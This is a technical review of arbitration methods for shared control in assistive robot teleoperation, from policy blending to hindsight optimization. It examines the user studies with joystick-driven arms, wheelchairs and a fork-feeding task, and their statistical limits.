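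The proof also excludes the case where α stays at 1 and $p$ stays at 0 whatever the user does, which an ordinary design could produce by accident. Suppose an aggressive robot measures the distance $d$ from its own hand and carries the hand to the wrong object. The distance is now zero, so confidence and α are both 1, and $p$ is 0 because the robot has no further to go. Pushing the joystick then has no effect. The 2012 experiment avoided this by measuring $d$ from the user's arm pose, so users who reached away from the object lowered the robot's confidence and regained control. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the hand will move, not that it will move in the direction the user wants.

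### Eight students and two objects

Dragan and Srinivasa designed their experiment with eight students mainly to study arbitration. Each student reached for the farther of two objects under all eight combinations of three factors: whether the object was easy to reach or at the limit of the interface's reach, whether the robot's prediction was right or wrong, and whether the assistance was timid or aggressive.

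For the right predictions, the researchers told the robot which object was the target. For the wrong ones, the robot used the nearest-object method, so the user could always correct the mistake by reaching far enough towards the target. The students first practised without assistance. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and modes, and adjusted their analysis for initial skill and practice.

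The average task took about 28 seconds. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, hard tasks 22.9 seconds and aggressive help 19.4 seconds (p ≤ 0.001 for each). These effects can't simply add up, because an easy task with a right prediction and timid help would then take about minus 8 seconds. Much of the extra time must come from particular combinations. One such combination in the analysis was aggressive help with a wrong prediction, which was significantly slower than timid help with a wrong prediction.

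| Task | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right prediction | About the same | Opinions split |
| Hard, right prediction | Aggressive, for every user | Aggressive |
| Easy, wrong prediction | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, wrong prediction | Timid | Timid |

Dragan and Srinivasa had also expected all three factors to interact, with aggressive help doing best on hard tasks when the prediction was right, and timid help doing best on easy tasks when it was wrong. The test for this interaction gave p = 0.11. They call this marginally significant and think more participants would strengthen the result, but it doesn't meet their own threshold of 0.05.

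### When is aggressive help worth the risk?

Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but the researchers had made the robot wrong in half the tasks, so they warn against concluding that timid help is better in general. They estimate from their data that aggressive help is more efficient if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. A robot can be wrong by predicting the wrong goal or by planning a bad movement, such as one that hits an undetected obstacle.

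The logic of such a threshold is simple. Suppose aggressive help saves $G$ seconds when the robot is right and loses $L$ seconds when it is wrong. If the robot is wrong with probability $w$, aggressive help saves time on average when

$$(1-w)\,G > w\,L, \quad\text{or}\quad w < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

A threshold of 16% means the loss is a little over five times the gain. If the estimate comes from a simple average like this one, the 19.4-second penalty at a 50% error rate implies that aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the robot was right and lost about 48 seconds when it was wrong.

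The 16% figure applies to a mix of tasks, half of them hard. On the easy tasks, aggressive help saved almost no time when the prediction was right, so even a low error rate would make it slower than timid help. On hard tasks alone, the robot could probably be wrong more often before timid help became better. The threshold also depends on how quickly users notice and correct a mistake, and 16% is only a rough estimate because it comes from eight people.

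### Speed and preference

Users generally preferred the faster mode (r = 0.66), but the strength of their preference did not always match the difference in time. On hard tasks where the robot predicted wrongly, some strongly preferred timid help even though the aggressive mode had slowed them less than it slowed others. On hard tasks where it predicted correctly, some strongly preferred aggressive help that saved them little time, because they appreciated the robot's precision. The correlation is also based on 32 ratings from only eight people.

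When the task was easy and the prediction was right, some users chose the timid mode because they felt more in control, although it was slightly slower and they admitted that the aggressive mode was more helpful. (The paper reports that these users preferred the aggressive mode, which must be a slip.) Others preferred the aggressive mode, and some followed the robot's movement without realizing that they were no longer in control, thinking that it was matching theirs very well. People can apparently lose control without noticing, at least while the robot does what they intended.

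*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa's shorter report of the same experiment, adds that users stopped trusting the aggressive mode once they had seen it go wrong. They could not tell from the robot's movement whether its prediction was right. The experiment mixed right and wrong predictions, so this distrust may have affected users' ratings even on tasks where the robot was right.

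Dragan and Srinivasa use task difficulty to explain two earlier findings that seemed to conflict. In a simulated environment, You and Hauser found that people preferred a fully autonomous mode for a complicated movement, in which they only clicked on a goal. D.-J. Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control when grasping objects. Autonomy saved a lot of time in the simulation, but the two modes took about equally long in the grasping experiment. The 2012 results also fit this pattern, since users wanted aggressive help on hard tasks and disagreed about easy ones. Gopinath and colleagues likewise read You and Hauser as showing that users accept a loss of control only for a significant gain in performance. The explanation is plausible, but the two earlier experiments also differed in their participants, interfaces and robots, any of which could have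 caused the different preferences.

### Letting users set the curve

If users want different amounts of help, no single arbitration curve will suit them all. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

Gopinath, Jain and Argall let users choose how much assistance they received. Thirteen uninjured people and four with spinal cord injuries used a joystick to control a Mico arm. In one task they reached for a mug or a box, and in the other they reached for one of two bowls with a spoon attached to the arm. Each person first tried direct teleoperation and three preset levels of assistance, then asked for changes in plain words. When someone asked for "more", an operator raised the ceiling θ₃ and lowered the two thresholds, starting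 in steps of 0.1. "A little more" meant half a step. The step size halved whenever a request reversed the previous one, which kept the settings from swinging back and forth. Everyone settled on a level, after 10 minutes on average.

The robot's confidence depended on both its distance from the object and how well the user's command agreed with its own. Including agreement helps because a user who pushes away from the predicted object lowers the robot's confidence immediately, even if the hand has not moved.

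The researchers conclude that some people kept more control even though this worsened their performance. In 7 of the 34 rounds of customization, the average time with the chosen level was at least one standard error longer than with the maximum level. In 14 rounds, the chosen level needed more mode switches. These counts are weak evidence. With three trials per level, a time difference that large would occur by chance in roughly five to eight of 34 rounds if the two levels were equally fast.

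The changes participants made to the assistance between the first and second tasks are more convincing. Uninjured participants reduced it (p = 0.006) although their performance got worse. Those with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020), became faster and switched modes less often. This suggests that people who can manage without help value control more, but the injured group had only four people.

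Injured participants were significantly slower than uninjured ones in direct teleoperation and at the minimum and maximum levels of assistance, but not at the level they chose themselves (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the two groups "statistically equivalent" at this level, but a test with only four people in one group cannot show that.

### Two safe commands and a collision

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that averaging the two commands is wrong whenever there is more than one good way to go, a problem that tuning the curve cannot solve.

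Suppose a wheelchair is heading straight towards a pillar and both are 60 cm wide, so their centres must stay at least 60 cm apart. The user steers for a point 80 cm to the left of the pillar's centre, and the robot's planner steers for one 80 cm to the right. Both routes are safe, but with α at 0.5 the two commands average out and the chair drives straight into the pillar. It misses only if α is below 0.125, which gives the user almost no help, or above 0.875, which almost completely overrules a user who was steering safely. Trautman objects that blending offers only these choices and that designers have to pick the weight by rule of thumb.

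He traces the problem to the order of the steps. The robot settles on its single best route and only then combines it with the user's command. His alternative keeps several possible routes for each and chooses the most probable combination:

$$P(h, f) \;\propto\; e^{-(h-f)^2/2\gamma}\; P(h)\; P(f)$$

In this simplified version, $h$ is the user's route and $f$ is the robot's. $P(h)$ comes from the user's input, and $P(f)$ is high for safe, efficient routes. The first factor is larger when the two routes agree, and a small γ makes the robot stay closer to the user's route.

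Suppose the robot's planner gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4. The user is clearly going left, and γ is 0.25 m². The right-hand route is 1.6 m from the user's, so its agreement factor is about 0.006 and its score is 0.6 × 0.006, or about 0.004. The left-hand route agrees with the user's, so it scores 0.4, about a hundred times as high. The robot goes left and can still help the user pass the pillar neatly.

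Trautman proves that blending is a special case of this method. If the user model and the robot model each have a single peak, the weighted average is the best answer, and the user's command gets more weight as the robot becomes less certain of its route. If either model has more than one peak, the average is generally not the best answer. He accepts that the average is still best when the user's favourite route and the robot's are close together, but he considers this the exception in cluttered places.

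He also objects that systems like Dragan and Srinivasa's use the same evidence twice. The user's commands help determine the predicted goal, and therefore $P$, and then enter the average again as $U$. This would be an error if the average were an estimate of where the user wants to go. But including $U$ can also give the user direct influence over the robot even when the predicted goal is wrong.

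The proof shows that Trautman's method is best by the measure it maximizes. Experiments would be needed to show whether people would steer better with it or like it more, and Trautman says he performed none.

### How can blending avoid the pillar?

Trautman concedes that averaging is appropriate when there is one sensible route, as there usually is when an arm reaches for a cup on an uncluttered table. The pillar example assumes that the robot sticks to its first plan. If the robot instead replans many times a second and α is a little below 0.5, the chair drifts to the left, and the robot may soon rank the left-hand route highest too. This works less well if the robot initially ranks the right-hand route much higher or the pillar is close.

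Another remedy is to reduce the robot's weight when the two commands disagree. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) notes that the weight can depend on this difference as well as on confidence in the predicted goal. Guler and colleagues use an S-shaped curve that lowers α as the distance between the user's target and the robot's grows. In the pillar example, α would fall towards zero and the user would pass on the left. But the user would get no help with steering, which is one of the outcomes Trautman complains about. This is a serious drawback unless the user steers well enough to get past the pillar without help.

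A designer can also check the blended command for collisions before the robot carries it out. Guler and colleagues do this with a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. If $h$ is the distance that remains before the robot enters a safety margin around the obstacle, the rule is approximately

$$\text{change in } h \;\ge\; -\kappa\, h$$

With κ at 0.5, a robot that is 10 cm from the margin may move at most 5 cm closer in the next step. At 2 cm it may move at most 1 cm closer, and at the margin it may not move any closer. The actual rule adds a term in $h^3$, which permits a faster approach from far away. The software looks for arm positions that follow the blended command as closely as possible without breaking the rule. Earlier systems often treated a near-collision as one penalty among others, so the robot could come close to a collision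 if that let it follow the command more closely.

Guler and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and with ten people who controlled a robot in virtual reality. With the filter, the robot spent less time inside the safety margin and kept a greater minimum distance from obstacles, without performing worse at the task. Participants reported more trust and less interference, and preferred shared control with the filter overall. The guarantee is approximate because the software solves the problem step by step and only to within a numerical tolerance.

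A filter prevents the collision but doesn't choose which side of the pillar to pass, so if the average still points at the pillar, the chair may stop in front of it. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes another problem with filters that ignore any command the robot classifies as unsafe. In one example, a robot faces a crowd waiting for an elevator. The user hears that the elevator is coming and steers straight ahead, knowing the crowd is about to clear. The robot lacks this information, so the filter blocks the command and the robot moves to the side, where it gets caught in the crowd. In another example, a driver sees a gap in traffic, perhaps after eye contact with another driver, but the filter keeps the car where it is.

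These are thought experiments too, and they depend on the user knowing something the robot's sensors miss. They also assume that Trautman's own method would keep a low-probability route through the crowd available for the user to choose, but his method would reject that route too if the robot wrongly gave it almost no probability. His examples make a good case against automatically overruling the user in moving crowds. A filter hinders the user much less when a robot arm works among stationary objects, where the sensors are usually right about what is solid.

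### Setting the weight by uncertainty

A recent design sets the weight from the whole belief about the user's goal, without measuring the distance to one predicted object. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, update the belief from the user's joystick commands and gaze. They then calculate its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the goals:

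$$\hat H = -\frac{\sum_i b_i \log b_i}{\log n}$$

Here $b_i$ is the probability of goal $i$ and $n$ is the number of goals. $\hat H$ is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The user's command gets the weight $\hat H$ and the robot's assistance gets $1-\hat H$. With six goals, a probability of 0.9 for one of them and 0.02 for each of the others gives the robot a weight of about 0.73.

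Model predictive control means that the software plans several steps ahead, picks the movement with the lowest total cost and keeps replanning. The cost here penalizes distance from the position the user asks for and distance from each goal, in proportion to its probability. Apart from speed limits and obstacles, and with the settings in the experiment, the lowest-cost position is

$$\hat H \times (\text{user's position}) \;+\; (1-\hat H)\times \sum_i b_i \,(\text{position of goal } i)$$

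This is policy blending again, with $P$ replaced by an average of the goals, so it has a version of the problem Trautman described. If the user might want either of two items and the other four are ruled out, the entropy is only 0.39. The robot's command then gets a weight of 0.61, even though the robot cannot tell which of the two the user wants, and it pulls the hand towards the midpoint between them.

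Twenty people, average age 22, used a game controller and a camera view to pick three items from a container in a set order. They tried the method and two other forms of model predictive control, in random order. One of the other forms weighted all the items by their distance from the hand. The other left the user in direct teleoperation until the hand came near a goal the researchers had specified in advance, then approached that goal automatically.

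| Average result | Weight from entropy | Takeover near a specified goal | Weight from distance to all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

All the differences in time, path length and input were significant (p < 0.001). The distance-based method did badly because the items lay close together, so it sometimes pulled the hand towards the wrong one. Participants often described it as abrupt. The takeover method was given the goal but started helping late. The robot's average share of control was 0.23 with that method and 0.68 with the entropy-based one. The entropy-based method typically reached 90% confidence in a goal after 2.6 seconds.

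Participants' ratings of the entropy-based and takeover methods did not differ significantly on any question, including those about control, effort and frustration. Either people hardly noticed saving almost seven seconds per item, or the questionnaire and sample were not sensitive enough to detect a difference. The result still suggests that a robot can do much more of the work without greatly reducing the user's feeling of control, provided that it usually guesses the goal correctly.

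Genua and colleagues did not test direct teleoperation, so their experiment cannot show how much the assistance helped compared with none. The methods they compared also differed in several ways at once. Only the entropy-based method used gaze, and people tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so the early help may have come more from the eye tracker than from how the method calculated the weight. The researchers plan to test the method without gaze.

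## Can the robot help before it knows the goal?

All three bites in the fork experiment require the fork's tip to point down, so the robot could start turning the fork before it had inferred which bite the person wanted. A blending rule that waits for confidence in one goal delays this help. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a method that can assist from the start by choosing the movement that is best on average over all the goals the user might have.

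Kris Hauser built a system in 2013 that also assisted for every goal at once, but his calculation worked only if the cost function was squared distance. Hindsight optimization works with any cost function for which the software can compute the cost-to-go. The 2015 paper tested it on a grasping task, and the longer 2017 paper added the fork experiment.

### A decision problem with one hidden part

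A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of acting step by step. At each step the robot sees the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a penalty, and then the state changes. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the robot cannot see part of the state and has to act on a belief about it. In shared control, the robot knows where its arm and the objects are, so Javdani and colleagues treat only the user's goal as hidden.

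At each step, the user gives a command $u$. The robot treats the command as evidence and updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule. It then chooses its own movement $a$, and the arm carries out both. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal never changes and that the user steers as if the robot were not helping. The user can still change how they reach the goal, for example by grasping a cup from another side.

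The robot looks for the policy with the lowest average cost. A policy $\pi$ is a complete plan for what the robot will do after every possible series of commands:

$$V^*(b) = \min_{\pi} \sum_g b(g)\, V_g^{\pi}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the current position, $b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $V_g^{\pi}(x)$ is the expected cost of reaching $g$ from $x$ under policy $\pi$. The minimum is outside the sum because the robot has to follow one policy without knowing the true goal.

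For a robot arm, nobody can compute this minimum exactly in a reasonable time. For every position the arm could reach, the software would have to consider how each movement might change the user's next command, how that command would change the belief, what the robot would do then, and so on. Fern and Tadepalli studied hidden-goal problems in a much simpler setting, where software suggests actions and the user accepts or rejects them. They proved that finding the best suggestions is PSPACE-complete even in that setting, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

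### Swapping the minimum and the average

Hindsight optimization moves the minimum inside the sum:

$$V^{\text{HS}}(b) = \sum_g b(g)\, \min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(x) = \sum_g b(g)\, V_g(x)$$

$V_g(x)$ is the lowest cost-to-go when the robot knows that the goal is $g$. The software now has to solve only one ordinary planning problem per goal, with nothing hidden, and average the answers. The robot picks the movement that makes this average smallest:

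$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a)$$

$Q_g$ is the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost-to-go to $g$ from wherever the step leads.

Moving the minimum inside the sum lets the robot use a different policy for each goal, which it could do only if someone told it the goal straight after its next movement. This makes the problem look easier than it is, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true cost. Since $V_g(x)$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching $g$, every policy's cost of reaching $g$ is at least $V_g(x)$. Averaging over the goals preserves this inequality for every policy, including the best one, so $V^{\text{HS}}(b) \le V^*(b)$.

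The two-goal example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the hand is at (0, 4), halfway between goal A at (−3, 4) and goal B at (3, 4), and both goals are equally likely. Each goal is 3 units away, so hindsight optimization estimates the remaining distance as 3 units. If the user gave no more commands, the robot would have to try one of the goals. Half the time it would choose correctly and travel 3 units. The other half, it would travel 3 units to the wrong goal and then 6 to the right one, so the average would be 6 units. If the user keeps steering, the true expected distance is between 3 and 6 units.

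### Why the robot never acts just to learn

Some movements help reveal the user's goal. If the robot moved its hand to a spot where a user who wants A and a user who wants B would push in opposite directions, the next push would show which one the user wants. An exact solution of the POMDP would weigh the extra time such a detour takes against the time it saves later. Hindsight optimization assumes that the goal will be known after the next step anyway, so it counts the extra time but no benefit, and the robot never takes a detour to gather information. Gopinath and Argall's system does try to gather information, by switching to the control mode that should best separate the goals.

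Javdani and colleagues consider it acceptable, and even an advantage, that the approximation doesn't make the robot look for information about the user's goal. They expect users to give commands continually, so the robot receives information anyway. In similar robotics problems, the approximation did about as well as methods that do look for information. The researchers also cite work in which people were frustrated when a machine treated them as a source of answers. A robot that moved its hand off the user's path to test them might well annoy them too.

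The software also has to predict what the user will do in later steps. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues assumed that the user would stop giving commands and the robot would finish alone. This assumption makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second and prevents errors in the model of the user from spoiling the planned movement. But it seems inconsistent with the argument that users supply information all the time. In the fork experiment, many users gave little input until the robot had turned the fork and brought it near all the bites. This did no harm there, because the robot could do that part without knowing the goal.

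### Two goals and one useful direction

At the start of the two-goal example, the hand is at (0, 0) and both goals are 5 units away. If the robot moves the hand one unit straight ahead, the distance to each goal falls to 4.24. If it moves the hand one unit towards B instead, the distances become 4 and 4.82, an average of 4.41. Going straight ahead leaves the hand closer on average, and it helps the user whichever goal they have in mind.

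A blending rule that helps only within 3 units of an object ($D = 3$) gives no help at this point. If the user keeps going straight ahead, help still hasn't started at (0, 4), where both goals are exactly 3 units away and confidence is zero. A larger $D$ would start the help earlier, but the robot would then have to pull towards one of two equally likely goals. With $D = 10$, it would begin with a weight of 0.5 and pull towards the wrong goal half the time.

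The direction of the robot's help changes smoothly as its belief about the goal changes. When cost is proportional to distance, each goal pulls the hand with a force proportional to the goal's probability, and the robot follows the sum of the pulls. In the table below, a strength of 1 is the help the robot gives when it is certain of the goal.

| Probability of B | Direction of help at (0, 0) | Strength at (0, 0) | Strength at (0, 4) |
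|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Straight ahead | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 16° to the right | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.92 | 32° to the right | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 37° to the right, straight at B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Halfway between the goals, no movement serves both, and the strength of the help equals the difference between their probabilities. Javdani and colleagues point out that the method then works like policy blending, giving more help as confidence rises. The two methods differ most where some movement still serves both goals.

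### Adding up evidence

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyzed hindsight optimization by treating the robot and its software as a machine the user operates and asking what the user can make it do. They found that the robot's belief about the goal adds up the evidence from every command, so it grows without limit while the user pursues one goal. A user who then changes their mind has to supply about as much evidence for the new goal as they gave for the old one.

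Suppose each command towards A adds 0.5 to the log odds for A over B. After 40 commands the total is 20, and the user needs 40 equally clear commands towards B to make the goals equally likely again. Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old total by a factor $k$ between 0 and 1 at each step. If $k$ is 0.9, the total can never rise above 5, which still means odds of about 150 to 1, and seven commands towards B are enough to make B the more likely goal. Jain and Argall's allowance for changes of goal has a similar effect. Javdani and colleagues do not need either adjustment as long as the goal is fixed.

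Aronson and Short also show that the user cannot produce some movements. In a simplified setting without obstacles, the robot always moves towards the region between the goals. The user's commands can change where in that region it is heading, but cannot make it move away from the region. Inside the region, the user can bring the hand to any point, but only by shifting the robot's belief about the goal and waiting for the hand to follow. They compare this to driving a car with only cruise control. Their analysis covers only the robot's own movement. In the experiments by Javdani and colleagues, the arm also carried out the user's command, so users could oppose the robot's movement, and some did.

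### Slowing down near a goal

In the cost function that Javdani and colleagues use, each moment costs a constant α until the hand comes within a distance δ of its target, and then the cost falls in proportion to the distance $d$ that remains. If the hand moves at a steady speed of one unit per moment, the cost-to-go is

$$V(d) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(d - \delta/2) & d > \delta \\[2pt] \alpha\, d^2 / (2\delta) & d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

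Each unit of progress toward the target saves α while the hand is farther away than δ, but only $\alpha d/\delta$ once it is closer, so the robot's help fades as the hand arrives. If δ is 5 cm, the help at 1 cm is a fifth of its full strength. Javdani and colleagues wanted this because they had seen people move quickly at first and then slow down to line up the hand, and they hoped to leave the last adjustment to the user.

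Most objects can be grasped in many ways, and the software treats each suitable hand position as a separate target. In one illustration, a ball has 16 targets. The ball's cost-to-go is that of the target with the lowest cost-to-go from the hand's current position, so the robot assists towards that grasp. But the software considers all 16 grasps when it infers the goal, because the user may prefer a different one.

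The lower cost near a target is also why the software treats hovering near an object as evidence that the user wants it, and this evidence builds up quickly. Suppose α is 0.1, the hand is a fifth of δ away from a cup, and the other object is beyond δ. Each idle step has a cost of 0.02 if the user wants the cup and 0.1 if they want the other object. At 50 steps a second, one second of hovering raises the odds for the cup by a factor of about 55.

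In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a search algorithm to generate thousands of simulated trials, varying the bottle positions and the error in the user's steering, to find cases where the robot failed to reach the right bottle within ten seconds. Many failures came from very poor steering or bottles that stood close together. But the robot also failed when the user steered nearly perfectly and one bottle stood just behind the other. It approached the front bottle on the way to the back one, inferred with high confidence that the user wanted the front one, and stopped there.

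The simulated user kept steering towards the back bottle, but its commands weakened as the hand neared each point on the planned path, and the robot's pull towards the front bottle cancelled them out. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the reduced cost near targets, the robot reached the correct bottle. A user who pushed as hard as possible could also free the hand, so a real person would eventually reach the back bottle, but only by overpowering the robot's pull. The researchers reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick. They suggest making δ smaller when objects are close together, which would keep most of the benefit of a gentle approach.

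### Ten people and three objects

The grasping experiment compared hindsight optimization with policy blending. Both methods inferred the goal in the same way and differed only in how they acted on the inference. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer an arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. One joystick moved the hand across the table, the other raised and lowered it, and a button closed the fingers. Users couldn't turn the hand directly, so both methods had to turn it for them. Each person picked up each object once with each method, and half started with blending.

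Participants were faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). The longer a trial took with blending, the more time hindsight optimization tended to save. Participants also noticed that they were faster.

They nevertheless felt less in control (p = 0.007) and leaned towards blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), with 4 as neutral. When asked whether they would like to use each method, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. Neither the preference nor the difference between these ratings was statistically significant. A t-test on the published mean and standard deviation of the preference rating gives p ≈ 0.08, so with ten people the result is compatible with either a real preference for blending or no preference.

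Javdani and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because in earlier studies people mostly preferred the faster method even when it gave them less control. One participant said that hindsight optimization made them a little faster after more practice, but still disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own". Another disliked it at first but came to prefer it slightly. Participants had been told nothing about either method, and the researchers think that an explanation or more practice might have changed the ratings.

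### Letting the robot work, or fighting it

In the recordings, people used the same assistance in two very different ways. Some who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot control most of the movement and gave only enough input to steer it to the right object. One of them never pushed the joystick along one of the three axes in any trial, because all three objects lay in the same direction along that axis and the robot was already moving that way.

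People who preferred blending often opposed the robot's movements, and not always because it had guessed the wrong goal. Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the true goal from the start. In the example they show, the user would still have opposed it at times, because it was heading for the right object by a different route from the one the user wanted. This user still finished faster than with blending.

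Better inference would not remove that kind of conflict. The cost function would have to describe how people like to reach for things as well as where they want to end up, and users may differ in this. The detailed recordings in the papers come from individual participants, so they don't show how common each way of using the robot was. They also don't show whether fighting the method led people to dislike it or the dislike came first.

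### Four ways to reach a bite

The fork experiment was larger and closer to real assistive use. Its 23 able-bodied participants were each assigned five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, policy blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. The researchers referred to the methods only by number. They excluded one participant who did not understand the instructions from the analysis. Another participant's data lacked the policy blending trials and the final ranking because one of the robot's fingers broke.

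The table shows how hindsight optimization compared with the other three. "Same" means that the difference was not significant.

| Outcome | Against direct teleoperation | Against blending | Against full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Higher | Higher | Same |
| Time | Faster | Faster | Slower |
| Mode switches | Fewer | Fewer | Same |
| Joystick input | Less | Less | More |
| "I felt in control" | Less | Less | More |
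| Seemed quick | Quicker | Quicker | Same |
| Liking and ranking | Same | Higher | Same |

Most of the differences in time and effort were highly significant (p ≤ 0.001). Users succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with blending, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.0498). Eight of the 22 users never changed modes with hindsight optimization.

Blending did surprisingly badly. It reduced joystick input, but it was no faster than direct teleoperation and didn't reduce mode switches or raise the success rate. On average, people liked it least and ranked it lowest. It seems to have done badly because it assisted so little. On average, the robot's confidence was high enough for it to assist only 31% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds to first reach that threshold, longer than the 18.5 seconds that the whole alignment took on average with hindsight optimization.

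In this experiment people preferred hindsight optimization to blending, the reverse of the tendency in the grasping experiment. Neither how much they liked it nor how they ranked it differed significantly from direct teleoperation, so the results do not show that they preferred it to no assistance. This is a modest result for a method that was faster, more successful and less work. With 22 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference.

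Full autonomy was the fastest mode and required no steering. Participants still ranked it below direct teleoperation on average, though the difference was not significant. One called it the fastest and easiest but complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted", and another said that it "made me feel inadequate". Participants could not choose their food or control the arm in this mode. A robot that asked which bite they wanted and then fetched it might have ranked much higher, so the result is weak evidence against autonomy itself.

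### Help at the right moment

The hard part of the fork task was turning the fork tip down before moving it to a bite, because the user had to change modes and rotate the fork about one axis after another. Hindsight optimization turned the fork straight away because every bite required it. Blending gave no help until the robot was confident in one bite, and by then the user had usually turned the fork already. One participant said that the robot would eventually line up the arm but that "most of the hard work was done by me". Others said that early help with turning the fork was the best part of hindsight optimization.

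The grasping task had the opposite order. The user first moved the hand towards an object, which was easy with two joysticks, and the robot turned the hand at the end. By then, blending had enough confidence in its predicted goal to help when the user needed it. Javdani and colleagues conclude that the timing of help mattered more than the amount. They add that people in the fork task became more frustrated when help came only during the part they could manage themselves. They suspect that people gave up control more willingly when it spared them the mode switches, which felt more tedious than moving the fork.

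This explanation of why blending failed is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Hindsight optimization gave more help as well as earlier help, so the two effects can't be separated. The grasping experiment also used a different input device and only participants who knew about robotics. A better test would give everyone the same amount of help and vary only its timing.

The comparison also depends on the version of blending. All the bites needed the same fork angle, so a wrong guess about the bite would have done no harm while the fork was turning. A blending system with a separate weight for rotation, like the one by Debus and colleagues that kept a cylinder at the correct angle, could also have turned the fork immediately. The experiment shows that waiting for confidence in one goal before helping is a poor strategy when the goals share the hardest step, but not that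 every form of blending has to wait.

### Blame and small corrections

Participants tended to blame the robot when they missed a bite, even in direct teleoperation, where it gave no assistance. Of the 19 people who failed at least once in that condition, only two commented on their own performance. Others wrote that the system "seemed off for some reason", and one blamed the joystick. Of the eight people who had a failure under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm's failure. With blending and hindsight optimization, people did not blame the system for misses.

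Javdani and colleagues take this to mean that people judge a robot's mistakes more harshly than their own. But the counts come from optional comments, and the participants had not been told which method was which, so someone who missed a bite with an unexplained "method 2" may reasonably have suspected the robot. The lack of blame under the two shared methods is more interesting, because the robot did contribute to those failures, but the only evidence for it is that people didn't blame the robot in their comments.

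Hindsight optimization had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, though not significantly. The robot's camera sometimes located a bite slightly to one side of its true position, and full autonomy then lowered the fork in the wrong place. With hindsight optimization, users who saw the error could try to correct it, and some succeeded, but the method kept moving the fork back to the wrong position.

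The reduced cost near a target was meant to leave room for such corrections, but it did not leave enough. Under the formula, the robot's pull shrinks as the fork approaches the software's estimate of the right position and grows again as the user moves the fork away. The pull acts like a spring attached to the wrong point, so the user has to keep pushing to hold the fork over the bite, and the fork starts to drift back when they let go. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect this and reduce its help.

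### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

The 2017 paper also tested helping before the goal is certain in a task where the person and the robot worked side by side. The analysis covers 26 people who tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot called HERB stamped the boxes. The person and the robot could not work on the same box at once. With hindsight optimization, the robot's hand never came within 8 cm of the person's. With a predict-then-act method that chose a box as soon as it was 50% confident, their hands were that close 0.44% of the time. But hindsight optimization took longer, at 65.9 seconds against 60.6 (p = 0.032), because the robot moved more slowly while it kept revising its plan. Participants' ratings depended on whether they had seen a collision, not on the method. The speed advantage of hindsight optimization in the joystick experiments therefore does not extend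 to every task.

It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the grasping or fork experiment with new participants. Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared hindsight optimization with blending in simulation, with a bottle as the goal and another object as an obstacle. As Trautman had predicted, blending with a fixed weight of 0.6 for the robot caused collisions whenever the user and the robot chose opposite sides of the obstacle, even when the user was nearly perfect. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions.

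That result should be read with caution because the user could not steer the arm into the obstacle in this comparison. The user's commands served only as evidence about the goal, and the robot's own plan determined the motion. With a single goal, hindsight optimization was identical to aggressive blending, in which the robot has full control. In the experiments by Javdani and colleagues, the robot added its movement to the user's, and adding two safe movements can cause a collision, just as averaging them can. Their cost function also ignored obstacles.

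*HARMONIC* (Newman, 2018) describes recordings of people doing a similar food task with a two-axis joystick, sometimes with assistance from the robot. Researchers can use the recordings to study how people's joystick input changes with the amount of assistance, but the recordings are not a new comparison of the methods.

Recent studies mostly compare their systems with other baselines. *Assistron* (2026), for example, combines a joystick and spoken commands with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its user study compares the system with joystick control alone and with the same kind of model under voice control alone. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* discusses CASPER, a predict-then-act system with a much more capable predictor than earlier ones. CASPER uses a vision-language model to work out what the user is trying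 to do, waits until it has confirmed one answer, and then carries out the whole skill by itself.

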